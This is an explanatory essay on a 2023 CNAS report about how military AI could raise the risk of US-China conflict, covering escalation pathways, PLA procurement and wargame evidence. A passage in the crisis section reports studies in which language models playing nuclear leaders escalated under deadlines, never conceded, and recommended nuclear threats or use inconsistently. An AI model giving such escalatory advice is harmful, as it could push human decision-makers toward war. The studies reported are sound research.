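# "U.S.-China Competition and Military AI": the 2023 CNAS report on how military AI could lead to conflict

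## The report, its authors and what it means by strategic risk

*U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* is a policy report about how military uses of artificial intelligence could make war between the United States and China more likely, and how the US government could lower that risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on US defense and foreign policy, published it on 25 July 2023. Jacob Stokes and Alexander Sullivan wrote it "with Noah Greene" (CNAS, 2023). Stokes works in the center's Indo-Pacific Security Program, and the report is more about Asia policy than computer science. It is intended for policymakers and scholars in the United States and allied countries. In February 2025, CNAS published a separate report, *Averting AI Armageddon*, which covers AI and nuclear weapons in the United States, China and Russia. Stokes wrote that report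 with Colin Kahl, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Nicholas Lokker.

The argument starts from two trends that the authors describe as "on a collision course". Relations between Washington and Beijing have worsened since the mid-2010s, to the point where President Joe Biden spoke of "extreme" competition, and AI has been developing very fast. As of mid-2023 most major AI advances were civilian, but the authors expected military ones to follow.

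Both trends were in the news when they wrote. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months before the report came out. In early February 2023 a US fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon that had drifted across the continental United States, and the two governments quarreled over it for weeks. That March, *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* (2023), a CNAS commentary in the South China Morning Post, connected the two events. It pointed out that even a balloon, a 200-year-old technology, had shown how fragile the relationship was, and that AI would bring new ways for machines to fail and for people to trust them too much. It also warned armed forces against repeating Microsoft and Google's rush to release chatbots. It called for confidence-building measures, which are agreed steps, such as notifications or exchanges of information, that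 lower the chance of misreading an opponent.

The report is part of a multi-year project on AI safety and stability that CNAS (2022) announced on 17 August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released, with money from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The project's three tasks were to head off catastrophic AI failures, improve the way the Pentagon checks that its AI is safe, and study how governments might govern computing power. Paul Scharre, then the center's director of studies, called the technology "powerful but brittle". CNAS also pointed out that military competition is interactive, so one country's precautions or shortcuts change the dangers that other countries face. This point matters more for the 2023 report than any of the three tasks. A day after the report came out, CNAS's *Sharper* (2023), a digest of the center's analysis, featured it first in an issue on AI safety and stability.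 The project still exists, and its current page, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*, lists a line of effort on how AI advances add to risks in the US-China security relationship, which is also a fair description of the 2023 report.

### The testimony of February 2024

On 1 February 2024, six months after publication, Stokes presented the report's argument to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission in October 2000 and requires it to report every year on what its *Notice of Open Public Hearing* calls "the national security implications of the economic relationship" between the two countries. The commission's hearing transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), shows that Stokes sat on a panel about China's race to transform its military through AI and quantum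 technology. The other two witnesses, Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Edward Parker, came from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization.

Stokes partly adapted his written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), from the report, as he notes at the outset. The testimony is a more convenient guide to the reasoning than the report's executive summary, which gives each causal link only a phrase, because it explains mechanisms such as how a drone might change a leader's willingness to act.

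The testimony differs from the report, though. Stokes is its only author and says that its policy views are his alone, and it covers events from the autumn of 2023, after the report appeared. Its angle is also narrower. In the report, Stokes and Sullivan ask how military AI could raise the danger between the two countries, whereas the matching part of the testimony is headed "Risks that China's Military AI Poses to the United States". Stokes calls his list of risks in the testimony "provisional" because, he says, it is too early to know them all.

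### Military AI and strategic risk

The authors define military AI as AI systems that armed forces can use for a range of applications, and they call it a broad category. It includes both a program that predicts when a truck engine will need a new part and an aircraft that chooses its own targets. "Killer robots" make up only part of one of the report's five themes.

"U.S.-China Competition and Military AI" defines strategic risks as "increased risks of armed conflict or the threat of nuclear war" involving the United States and China. The authors adapted this wording from a joint statement on "strategic stability" that Biden and Vladimir Putin issued in June 2021. Strategic stability is the more usual term in this field, but Stokes and Sullivan explain in a footnote that they did not use it because it has many competing definitions, some of which cover only certain aspects of the balance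 of nuclear forces.

The choice changes what falls inside the study. On one common narrow reading, two nuclear powers are strategically stable as long as neither could gain by striking first. Suppose American and Chinese ships exchange fire in the South China Sea, sailors die, and neither side's nuclear forces come into it at all. Strategic stability in the narrow sense might come through that day intact. Strategic risk in the authors' sense would not, because armed conflict is enough. Since many of the plausible ways for AI to cause trouble begin with ships, aircraft and sensors well below the nuclear level, the wider term suits the subject better. (The older one survives in a single place, a recommendation to make military AI part of diplomacy with China on "nuclear weapons and strategic stability".)

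The report's definition of strategic risk leaves out scale. It covers both a brief clash between patrol vessels and the threat of a nuclear exchange, so when the report says that some use of AI raises strategic risk, readers can't tell by how much.

### The five pathways

A pathway, in the report, is a causal link through which some use of military AI could undermine stability and increase strategic risk. The word commits the authors to more than a catalog of worrying machines. For each entry they owe the reader a chain that runs from the technology, through some change in what commanders can do or know or how long they have to decide, to a choice or a mishap that brings fighting closer. Strictly they speak of five *categories* of pathway, since each heading can hold several such chains. In their order:

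1. Individual improvements in capability that combine to give China a military edge.
2. The effects of AI on decision-making and on the information that decision-makers rely on.
3. Uncrewed autonomous systems: vehicles with no crew aboard that carry out some or all of their tasks without a human operator.
4. Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), the business of finding and watching an opponent's forces.
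5. Command, control and communications (C3), the means by which commanders direct their forces and stay in touch with them.

These five categories overlap because they are different kinds of things. The first is an outcome, a shift in relative strength, to which the other four could all contribute. The third is a class of equipment, and the last two are jobs that militaries have always had to do. A swarm of drones that searches for warships and passes their positions to a missile battery, for example, belongs in the third, fourth and fifth categories. The overlap doesn't weaken an argument about causes, but adding the five together would be meaningless because some things would be counted more than once.

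The report includes nuclear weapons in its definition of strategic risk but has no separate heading for them. In the testimony, Stokes keeps the report's five headings in the same order and adds nuclear weapons as a sixth.

The list omits two familiar worries, proliferation and arms racing. The omission of proliferation, the spread of military AI to more states or to armed groups, follows fairly directly from the definitions, which concern danger between two named governments. Omitting arms racing, in which each side builds because the other is building, was more of a choice, and it fits a view already present in the center's work. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), an article that CNAS lists among the project's readings, accepts that countries are competing to adopt AI for military use but denies that this is an "arms race." One can accept that and still think the competition dangerous,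 for instance because it tempts both sides to field systems before testing them properly. The project's founding announcement came close to saying so, but none of the five headings is devoted to that worry.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Most of the pathways end in escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Specialists sort escalation into three types according to what the people responsible intended. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan, Mueller and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, organized its advice on managing escalation around these types well before the current wave of AI. The study drew on cases from the First World War to Somalia in the early 1990s and, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal (2008), on two structured exercises in expert judgment, one on a war between China and the United States over Taiwan.

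Escalation is *deliberate* when a leader chooses it knowingly. For example, a Chinese leader might order the sinking of an American drone boat during a standoff, knowing that this will escalate the standoff but betting that the United States will not go to war over an unmanned boat.

*Inadvertent* escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and the other unexpectedly sees the act as escalatory. For example, the US Navy might send a group of uncrewed submersibles to look for a crashed aircraft near Hainan, the island where China bases submarines that carry nuclear missiles. The Americans would consider this a salvage job, but Beijing might think they were hunting for its nuclear deterrent and put its forces on alert.

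*Accidental* escalation comes from an error or malfunction. For example, the navigation software on a patrol drone might fail, causing the drone to fly into the bridge of a Chinese destroyer and kill several officers.

These cases are invented, but Stokes sorts the risks of autonomous uncrewed systems the same way in his testimony. Leaders could escalate deliberately because drones put fewer of their own people at risk or because drones work better, states could provoke each other with drone operations they had thought tolerable, and the machines could go wrong. Other technologies can also lead to all three. In a policy brief, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, connected failures in AI systems that influence military decisions to each kind of escalation. An attack on an opponent's AI could set off cascading failures that nobody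 planned (accidental). A badly trained system could feed commanders false information on which they then act (inadvertent). And a government that discovers its own AI has been compromised might start to doubt whether its key weapons will work or survive, and decide to move first if war already looks close (deliberate).

The distinction matters mainly because the remedies differ. Better testing might have saved the officers on the destroyer, but it would not have helped with the salvage mission, where every machine worked perfectly but no one called Beijing. Neither measure would do much to stop a leader who has weighed the odds and wants to escalate.

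### Scope, method and the question of pace

The report has four parts. The first describes how China's leaders see AI's role in the civilian economy and in modernizing the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. The second sets out how military AI could lead to conflict. The third assesses three groups of responses: limiting China's military AI while advancing America's, managing military AI responsibly in the United States, and diplomacy. The fourth makes nine recommendations to the U.S. government.

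The report has no matching account of how the United States approaches military AI. Stokes and Sullivan acknowledge this, citing their readership and their own expertise, and refer readers to other works, including Scharre's book *Army of None*. That choice is reasonable for an American policy paper, but it limits the analysis, because escalation involves two parties and the report examines only one closely. For example, the report presents a Chinese edge as a source of danger in its first pathway but has no counterpart for an American edge, which planners in Beijing would presumably rank as their top concern.

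The authors explain how a given use of AI could lead to conflict but do not estimate how probable that is. They conclude that military AI "will likely deepen U.S.-China rivalry and increase strategic risks", without quantifying "likely" or ranking the five pathways. They probably could not have done much better with public information. Stokes told the commission that the field is unusually difficult to study because the technology is mostly intangible and changes quickly, and because China keeps its military applications secret. Still, a coherent causal story can describe something that almost never happens, so each of the five pathways needs checking against whatever evidence exists.

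The authors are cautious about the pace of change. They write that most of the changes AI brings in the near and middle term will be "incremental and narrow", while some in the middle to long term "could be revolutionary and general". They attach no years to these terms, and the middle term falls in both periods, so the forecast would be hard to disprove. Wang quoted both halves in *China’s military AI advances likely to raise risk of US conflict*, a news story for the South China Morning Post. Stokes stressed the cautious side when he repeated the judgment in 2024. He compared AI to electricity and the railroads, general-purpose technologies whose uses nobody could list in advance, and said a possible AI revolution in warfare was "still in its infancy, if it happens at all".

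The authors qualify this caution by noting that China discloses little about its military modernization, so a secret breakthrough could someday surprise the United States. The warning is fair but hard to weigh, because a lack of visible Chinese progress could mean either that China is keeping its progress secret or that it has made little.

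## How AI could shift the military balance towards China

The report's first pathway needs no killer robot and no malfunction. In his testimony, Stokes calls a shift in the overall military balance "perhaps the most likely source" of strategic risk from military AI. He admits that such a shift would be hard to measure and that AI alone would not explain it. Laid out in full, the argument has four premises:

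1. AI makes maintenance, logistics, training and some combat systems somewhat better.
2. These small gains add up to a real gain in military strength.
3. China may gain more than the United States does.
4. If the balance tips towards Beijing, war becomes likelier.

Few people would dispute that AI brings gains or that the gains add up. The argument depends on whether those gains favor China and whether a Chinese advantage would lead to war.

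### Small gains in dull places

Stokes expects the most practical near-term uses of AI to be mundane ones that get the PLA more military capability for each renminbi it spends. These uses are in maintenance, logistics, training and decision support, which he calls "back office" functions. These functions get less attention than front-line weapons, but he argues that a modern military depends on them just as much.

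Suppose an air force owns 1,000 fighters, and 600 of them are fit to fly on a given day. Software that predicts which parts are about to fail raises that number to 660. The air force has gained 60 usable aircraft without buying any, and the change would be hard to spot in satellite photographs of its bases. Gains in different areas can also multiply. If the number of flyable aircraft, the sorties per aircraft and the hits per sortie each rise by 5 percent, total hits rise by almost 16 percent. But if the opponent makes the same gains, the ratio of one side's hits to the other's doesn't change.

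For combat systems, Stokes cites the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies in a team with a crewed fighter. He thinks it could improve on what pilots do alone without completely changing air combat. A complete change would probably require fully autonomous aircraft, which can stay up longer and maneuver harder because they carry no pilot. China is developing a wingman called the FH-97A, and it showed aircraft of this general type at its Victory Day parade in September 2025, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (2026). The United States has them too. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler judges that capable autonomy is close for large aircraft such as Anduril's YFQ-44A but much further off for small, cheap drones, which can't carry the necessary computers, sensors and batteries.

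### What the PLA wants from AI

Xi Jinping has told the PLA to "basically complete" its modernization by 2035 and to become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century. The PLA describes three stages of modernization: mechanization (fielding modern equipment), informatization (linking it through networks), and intelligentization (building in AI and other emerging technologies). In 2020 Beijing added the goal of speeding up the "integrated development" of all three by 2027. Stokes takes this to mean that China will pursue the stages at the same time.

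AI also fits the way the PLA expects to fight. Its theorists write of "systems destruction warfare", based on the observation that the networks that make US forces powerful also make them dependent on one another. China does not need to sink every American ship if it can cut the satellite links the ships use for targeting, or the system that supplies them. Those weak points shift during a battle, and Stokes argues that only computers could process enough information to find them in time.

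Beijing hopes to get much of the technology from its private sector. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the state takes selected commercial advances for the PLA's use, though Stokes notes that the policy's scope in practice is unclear. According to CNAS, Chinese officials present the policy as an advantage over Washington.

PLA writers seem interested in using AI for logistics as well as combat. For the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles published in PLA-linked journals and newspapers between January 2024 and July 2025. Many dealt with "kill chains", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Official PLA media also often discussed logistics, including warehousing and faster delivery to the front. The researchers warn that journal articles may not reflect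 what PLA units do.

### Obstacles inside China

Stokes doubts that money and ambition will be enough. In earlier stages of modernization, China could copy or steal designs from the United States and Russia, but intelligentization requires equipment and ways of fighting that nobody has yet worked out. American and allied technology controls make developing them harder. The PLA also lacks skilled people to run AI systems, and its bureaucracies protect their own interests. When Stokes testified, most of the PLA's AI resources appeared to sit with one service, the Strategic Support Force, which might have been reluctant to share what it built. Corruption could weaken AI programs, as it reportedly did parts of the nuclear missile force. China's large fleets of ships and aircraft will also cost more to run as they age, which could leave less money for AI, especially if the economy struggles.

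The Communist Party's insistence on political control could make the PLA either less or more willing to rely on AI. Commanders might reject a model whose behavior they can't predict or explain. Or China's leaders might trust a programmable machine more than they trust people, a possibility that Stokes left open in 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives the second possibility some support, reporting that the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

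CSET reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers and researchers, defense engineers and academics. Many of the writers feared that the PLA was still behind the US military in AI. They complained about poor military data, inadequate high-end sensors and weak testing, and doubted that communications would survive an intense war. In the newer articles that Wang and colleagues read, PLA authors still worried about scarce data and about commanders who don't understand AI.

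### What the PLA has been trying to buy

Procurement records are better evidence than journal articles because they show that someone intends to spend money. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study that Stokes relied on in his testimony, covered 343 PLA equipment contracts and found seven areas of interest in AI, including autonomous vehicles, predictive maintenance and logistics, training, and automated target recognition.

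Probasco and colleagues, also at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, public notices in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites companies to bid. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the relevant notices, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. Comparing these 9,000 requests with the earlier study's 343 contracts doesn't measure growth, because requests show only what the PLA wanted to buy. The newer study also defines "AI-related" broadly, including data collection and specialized chips.

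Most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA is trying out prototypes. It seems to be courting commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry, although many requests are closed to companies less than three years old. Many target American strengths. The PLA asked for AI that could identify submarines from sonar data, track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and calculate the orbits of satellites. In one notice, it sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. In others, it requested chips designed by the American firms Nvidia and AMD.

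The requests are good evidence of intent, and they match the doctrine of attacking the links between US forces, but they are much weaker evidence of a shift in the balance. Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the requests produced anything that worked or that the PLA adopted. The notices have since gone offline and the paper doesn't cite them individually, so outsiders would struggle to check the findings. The paper concentrates on sensing, command, communications and cyber operations, and largely leaves autonomous vehicles and training to later papers, so it covers little of the back-office work that Stokes's argument depends on. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens (2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far AI has entered the PLA's current forces.

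### The American side of the comparison

American use of AI is easier to observe because American forces have been using it in combat. In the air campaign against Iran in 2026, the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days with help from Palantir's targeting software, the Maven Smart System. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, computer vision, which recognizes objects in images, raised the number of targets analysts could process in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000.

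Those numbers strongly support the premise that AI improves staff work, but they also show its limits. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, so if the figures are comparable, the software could process targets roughly 15 times faster than US forces struck them. Something else limited the pace of strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions or human approval. Steckler argues that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not change how the United States fights. He compares the number of targets to the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed more than 175 children and teachers. The strike is under formal investigation, and Steckler does not say whether AI had any part in it. Claude was reportedly also used in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, but its role is unclear.

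Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, spends most of his paper on why AI will spread slowly through the US military. He sorts the barriers into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to deliver several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator program, but it had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The Army spent a decade trying to pair Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, a forerunner of the loyal wingman. The Shadow took too long to launch and couldn't fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war, but the program ran until 2025. Steckler also describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024 because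 he was unsure about using the system in combat.

China's military shares many of the problems this paper describes in the U.S. military, including messy data, cautious commanders and too few people who understand the technology. The United States has more combat experience, but China has an advantage in manufacturing. Chinese firms hold over 80 percent of the world market for commercial drones, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Steckler thinks a major war would remove most political and bureaucratic barriers but could not fix shortages of components. So the premise that AI favors China looks unproven for software and more plausible for very large numbers of cheap drones.

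### Would a Chinese edge make war likelier?

Stokes's last premise is that if AI improvements tip the balance in Beijing's favor, "the risks of conflict could rise". He doesn't explain why, but the usual argument is that deterrence would weaken. If Chinese leaders hold back from attacking Taiwan partly because they doubt they could beat the United States, anything that removes that doubt makes an attack more tempting.

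That is plausible, but a country whose position improves every year also has a reason to wait, while its rival has a reason to act before it loses more ground. There is also a danger even if the balance doesn't change. Gains from software are hard to see from outside, so Beijing and Washington could each come to expect victory, and would then have less reason to compromise.

Treating only a Chinese military advantage as dangerous makes sense if China is the country that might use force to change the status quo and American power deters it. The Chinese scholars Ding Yi (Shanghai University of Political Science and Law) and Jiang Tianjiao (Fudan University) instead argue in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of the United States' AI-enabled armaments on China-US strategic stability", 2025) that the threat comes from Washington's attempt to preserve its military superiority and hegemony.

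"U.S.-China Competition and Military AI" divides strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. Crisis stability is the lack of a strong motive to strike first. AI could erode it by improving American bombers and missiles, helping the United States find China's missile bases and submarines, and strengthening American missile defenses. Together, these changes would leave China less able to retaliate, so striking first would look more attractive. The report also warns that commanders could rely too heavily on AI in a nuclear crisis. Arms-race stability is high when one side's new weapons don't provoke the other to build more. The report expects American AI to force China to respond, and it sees little hope of verifying limits on AI because the software can be hidden in ordinary computers.

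The article's evidence is uneven. One of its examples, a drone tanker that refuels a fighter jet, is only distantly related to a nuclear first strike. The article describes American programs as a bid for dominance and China's new missiles as a forced response, which is as one-sided as the American report but in China's favor. Its advice is also similar to that report's, namely that China should build up its own AI-enabled forces while promoting global rules and looking for ways to cooperate. Stokes accepts part of the article's argument. He told the commission that Chinese experts fear for their nuclear deterrent if the United States fields AI that can track missiles, and that this may be one reason China is expanding its arsenal.

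Together, the two arguments describe a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis defined in 1978 as a situation in which many of the steps a state takes to increase its own security reduce the security of others. On that view, an American advantage can also raise strategic risk by pushing China to build more.

### Is it an arms race?

Ding and Jiang warn of an arms race in AI. Paul Scharre of CNAS rejected that label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, using a definition that the scholar Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Wallace defined an arms race as abnormally fast growth in military spending by two or more rivals at the same time, caused by their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows more than 10 percent and can reach 25. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research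 and development in 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. That was too little to be driving total military spending, though AI spending itself could still have been growing very fast.

American budgets have changed since then. Steckler puts US defense appropriations at about $1 trillion for 2026, and President Trump has asked for $1.5 trillion for 2027. If Congress approves it, that 50 percent rise would be far above Wallace's threshold. But Wallace's test also requires a matching surge in China, and AI is still not the obvious cause, since the $4.2 billion requested for the Pentagon's AI infrastructure is less than 0.3 percent of the total request. Scharre's conclusion about AI probably still holds, even if the wider military competition now looks more like a race than it did in 2021.

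Scharre's article also describes two ways competition could leave both countries worse off without a surge in spending. Each might automate more of its forces to keep up with the other's speed, until people lose control of the fighting. Each might also skip tests to field its systems first. His example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000, an Osprey encountered that condition and crashed, killing 19 service members.

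Scharre argues that a slow bureaucracy does not protect against this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first deployment, yet it entered production before its first test flight. The barriers that Steckler describes could therefore delay American AI without making it safer. In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to the staff and 80 percent to the budget of its weapons-testing office.

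## How AI could start or worsen a crisis

One of the report's five pathways, a shift in the military balance, would take years. The other four could cause harm within days or minutes, during a crisis or after an incident at sea. Experiments are relevant to two of these, decision-making and uncrewed systems, and a large wargame covers part of the argument about command networks. The surveillance pathway and the nuclear argument based on it are supported only by reasoning.

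### Faster and worse decisions

In his testimony, Stokes says military AI could harm decision-making in three ways. It could leave leaders less time, give them bad information, or tempt a rival to disrupt their deliberations with large-scale information operations.

Time pressure would spread from one side to the other. If Chinese software can find American ships and plan a strike on them in minutes, American commanders who take hours to decide may lose their ships before they act. Fear of that loss would drive the spiral of automation that Scharre warned about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that leaders who fear losing a conventional war before they have time to think might adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack but before anything has landed. Or they might give local commanders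 advance permission to fire.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of them with a deadline. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing actions on a scale that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000. Using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. No model ever made a concession, even when it was losing.

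The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects. With a deadline, the losing side knew when its loss would become final, which made a last gamble attractive. The deadlines didn't shorten the time a model had to think. The games are good evidence that a model's restraint in one setting is a poor predictor of its behavior in another, but they don't test whether AI will leave human leaders too little time.

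AI could worsen a crisis by giving leaders bad advice, a risk researchers can study by testing what models recommend. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and put every prompt to each model five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of their answers. Both of those models are Chinese. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers. The scenarios have no correct answers, and a threat may sometimes be sensible, so these rates don't show how often the models were wrong.

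The inconsistency is more troubling. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, so an officer who asked once wouldn't know that asking again might bring different advice. The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons, and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

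Bad advice does harm only if people follow it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the US Military Academy with the general public on *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output without looking for mistakes. The military group was less susceptible and had a more accurate view of what AI can do, which suggests that training helps. The experiment didn't cover mid-career or senior officers, who would advise a president. Training would also be little help if standing orders told staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warranted. The PLA is certainly looking for software to speed up decisions, and many of the procurement requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are for programs that merge data for this purpose.

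Information operations are the least developed part of this pathway, and Stokes left them to another witness. The concern is that a government could flood a rival's public and officials with fabricated evidence, such as a video of the rival's sailors being shot in the water. Leaders would then lose hours checking it, or face a furious public before they had finished. But governments have their own intelligence, and officials already distrust what circulates in a crisis. If fakes become common enough, leaders dismissing a true report may be the larger danger.

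### Uncrewed systems

Drones could make leaders more willing to act because no crew is at risk. If leaders order more patrols as a result, there will be more encounters, each with a chance that the other side misreads a maneuver or the software fails. The speed of autonomous systems could also make a crisis worse. In a RAND wargame on "thinking machines", published in 2020, that speed led to escalation the players had not intended. However, this was one early game with imagined technology, so it is closer to an illustration of the risk than a measurement of it.

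The main objection is that leaders are less likely to retaliate when they lose a drone, because nobody is on board. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg makes this argument in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, though he agrees that the lack of a crew also makes leaders more willing to send drones into disputes.

Seven wargames tested that second claim. The 28 players, all with military experience, formed small teams and had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams were told they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost a crewed plane and the four people in it. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. In a survey, 158 US military officers also favored a milder response to the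 loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived.

Seven games are too few to support statistical conclusions, although a split of none out of four against three out of three is striking. The players were all on the American side, and the Predator is flown by remote control, so the games provide little evidence about how Beijing would react or about autonomous machines. Restraint also carries a risk, because a rival who expects no retaliation has less reason to hold fire.

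Whether drones make war more or less likely therefore depends on how many more incidents they cause and how much less likely each one is to escalate. If they triple the number of incidents but make each one a tenth as likely to escalate, the total risk falls by 70 percent. If they cause ten times as many incidents, each half as likely to escalate, the risk rises fivefold. The experiments support the direction of each effect, but they don't establish how large it is.

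One real case fits the optimistic view. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. The United States lost the drone but did not strike back. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian pilot's conduct would have broken the two countries' Incidents at Sea agreement if the American aircraft had carried a crew. Tom Shugart, who wrote CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), doubts that better rules would have prevented the incident, because a state can break an agreement if it wants to.

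### Surveillance

Militaries collect far more images and signals than their analysts can examine. AI can search them all and find patterns, for example that certain supply ships always leave port two days before a missile exercise. Stokes expects AI to be particularly effective at this kind of work.

Better surveillance becomes dangerous when it makes forces easier to hit, especially at sea. Shugart's CNAS report explains that in naval missile warfare, the side that first lands an effective attack usually wins, and a smaller navy that surprises a larger one can become the larger one within minutes. A commander who has found the enemy fleet but may lose track of it by tomorrow therefore has a reason to fire tonight. An enemy that knows it has been found has a reason to scatter its ships, which can look like preparation for war.

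Yet surveillance can also reassure a government, which has less reason to fear a surprise attack if it can see the other side's bombers sitting on their runways. The overall effect probably depends on whether AI is better at detecting preparations for an attack or at helping to target one, and no experiment has compared the two.

Stokes also warns that AI could support new kinds of surveillance where norms are weak or absent. His example is the surveillance balloon. Governments have long tolerated spy satellites and shot at spy planes, but they had no settled response to a balloon flying at an altitude between the two. When one crossed the United States in early 2023, Beijing said it was a civilian airship that had blown off course, while Washington called it a spying mission and a violation of US sovereignty. The US secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing, and after the United States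 shot the balloon down, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

AI could make surveillance balloon flights more common, because software can steer a balloon by moving it to altitudes where the wind blows in the right direction. It is unclear how much AI the 2023 balloon used, so the episode is weak evidence about AI. It is still good evidence that unfamiliar surveillance can damage relations when there are no rules for it.

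### Command networks

Stokes expects the PLA to bring AI into command, control and communications in three steps. It would first use AI to improve cyberattacks on an opponent's networks. It would then use software, which Chinese experts have called a "command brain", to direct drones, allocate scarce munitions and draft battle plans. Last, it would use AI for strategic and political decisions, though he thinks the Communist Party will hesitate to take that step for some time because it insists on tight control.

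The danger is that AI would improve both military command and attacks on it. AI would deepen the dependence on networks that PLA theorists already hope to exploit, and it would help each side break the other's networks. A commander with excellent targeting data might then expect to lose it within hours, which creates what Stokes calls "use or lose" pressure. The opponent knows this, expects an early attack and feels the same pressure.

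The worry that AI could start or worsen a crisis is older than modern AI. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* recounts that the film *WarGames* led President Ronald Reagan to start the Defense Department's first study of its cyber vulnerabilities.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, came closest to testing it. They ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 groups, at sites including the Naval War College, MIT and Stanford. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, some knew their own system was vulnerable, some faced both and some neither. In the first scenario, 39 groups put nuclear forces on alert, but none used nuclear weapons. Schneider and colleagues concluded that fear of cyber vulnerability gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. They saw more danger in overconfidence, because faith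 in a cyber weapon encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces.

That counts against the simplest version of "use or lose", in which a frightened government uses its nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about conventional missiles, which a commander might fire much more readily. The game also did not involve AI, and the conventional version of the argument remains untested.

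### Nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. China, like other nuclear powers, protects that ability partly by hiding weapons on trucks and in submarines. Stokes warns that AI might track both by combining data from many sensors, especially quantum sensors. In 2024 he called this theoretical but possibly feasible in the medium term. A government that thought its weapons could be tracked might disperse them early in a crisis, prepare to launch on warning, or build more.

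Horowitz thinks the technical obstacles are large. The attacker has to track all the launcher trucks continuously, pass their locations to its weapons and hit them before they move, while the defender is trying to hide them. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 trucks, and each attempt were independent, its chance of destroying all 50 would be about 8 percent. Even at 99 percent per truck, it would be only 61 percent.

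Submarines are even harder to find, because underwater drones have little room for batteries and sensors, and radio barely works underwater. That may change, because AI also speeds up research. If AI made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would advance as much by 2040 as it would have in a century at the old pace. Submarines now under construction would still be in service then.

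Even if the defender doesn't believe a first strike could destroy all its missiles, it could change its plans out of worry that only two or three would survive and that missile defenses might stop those.

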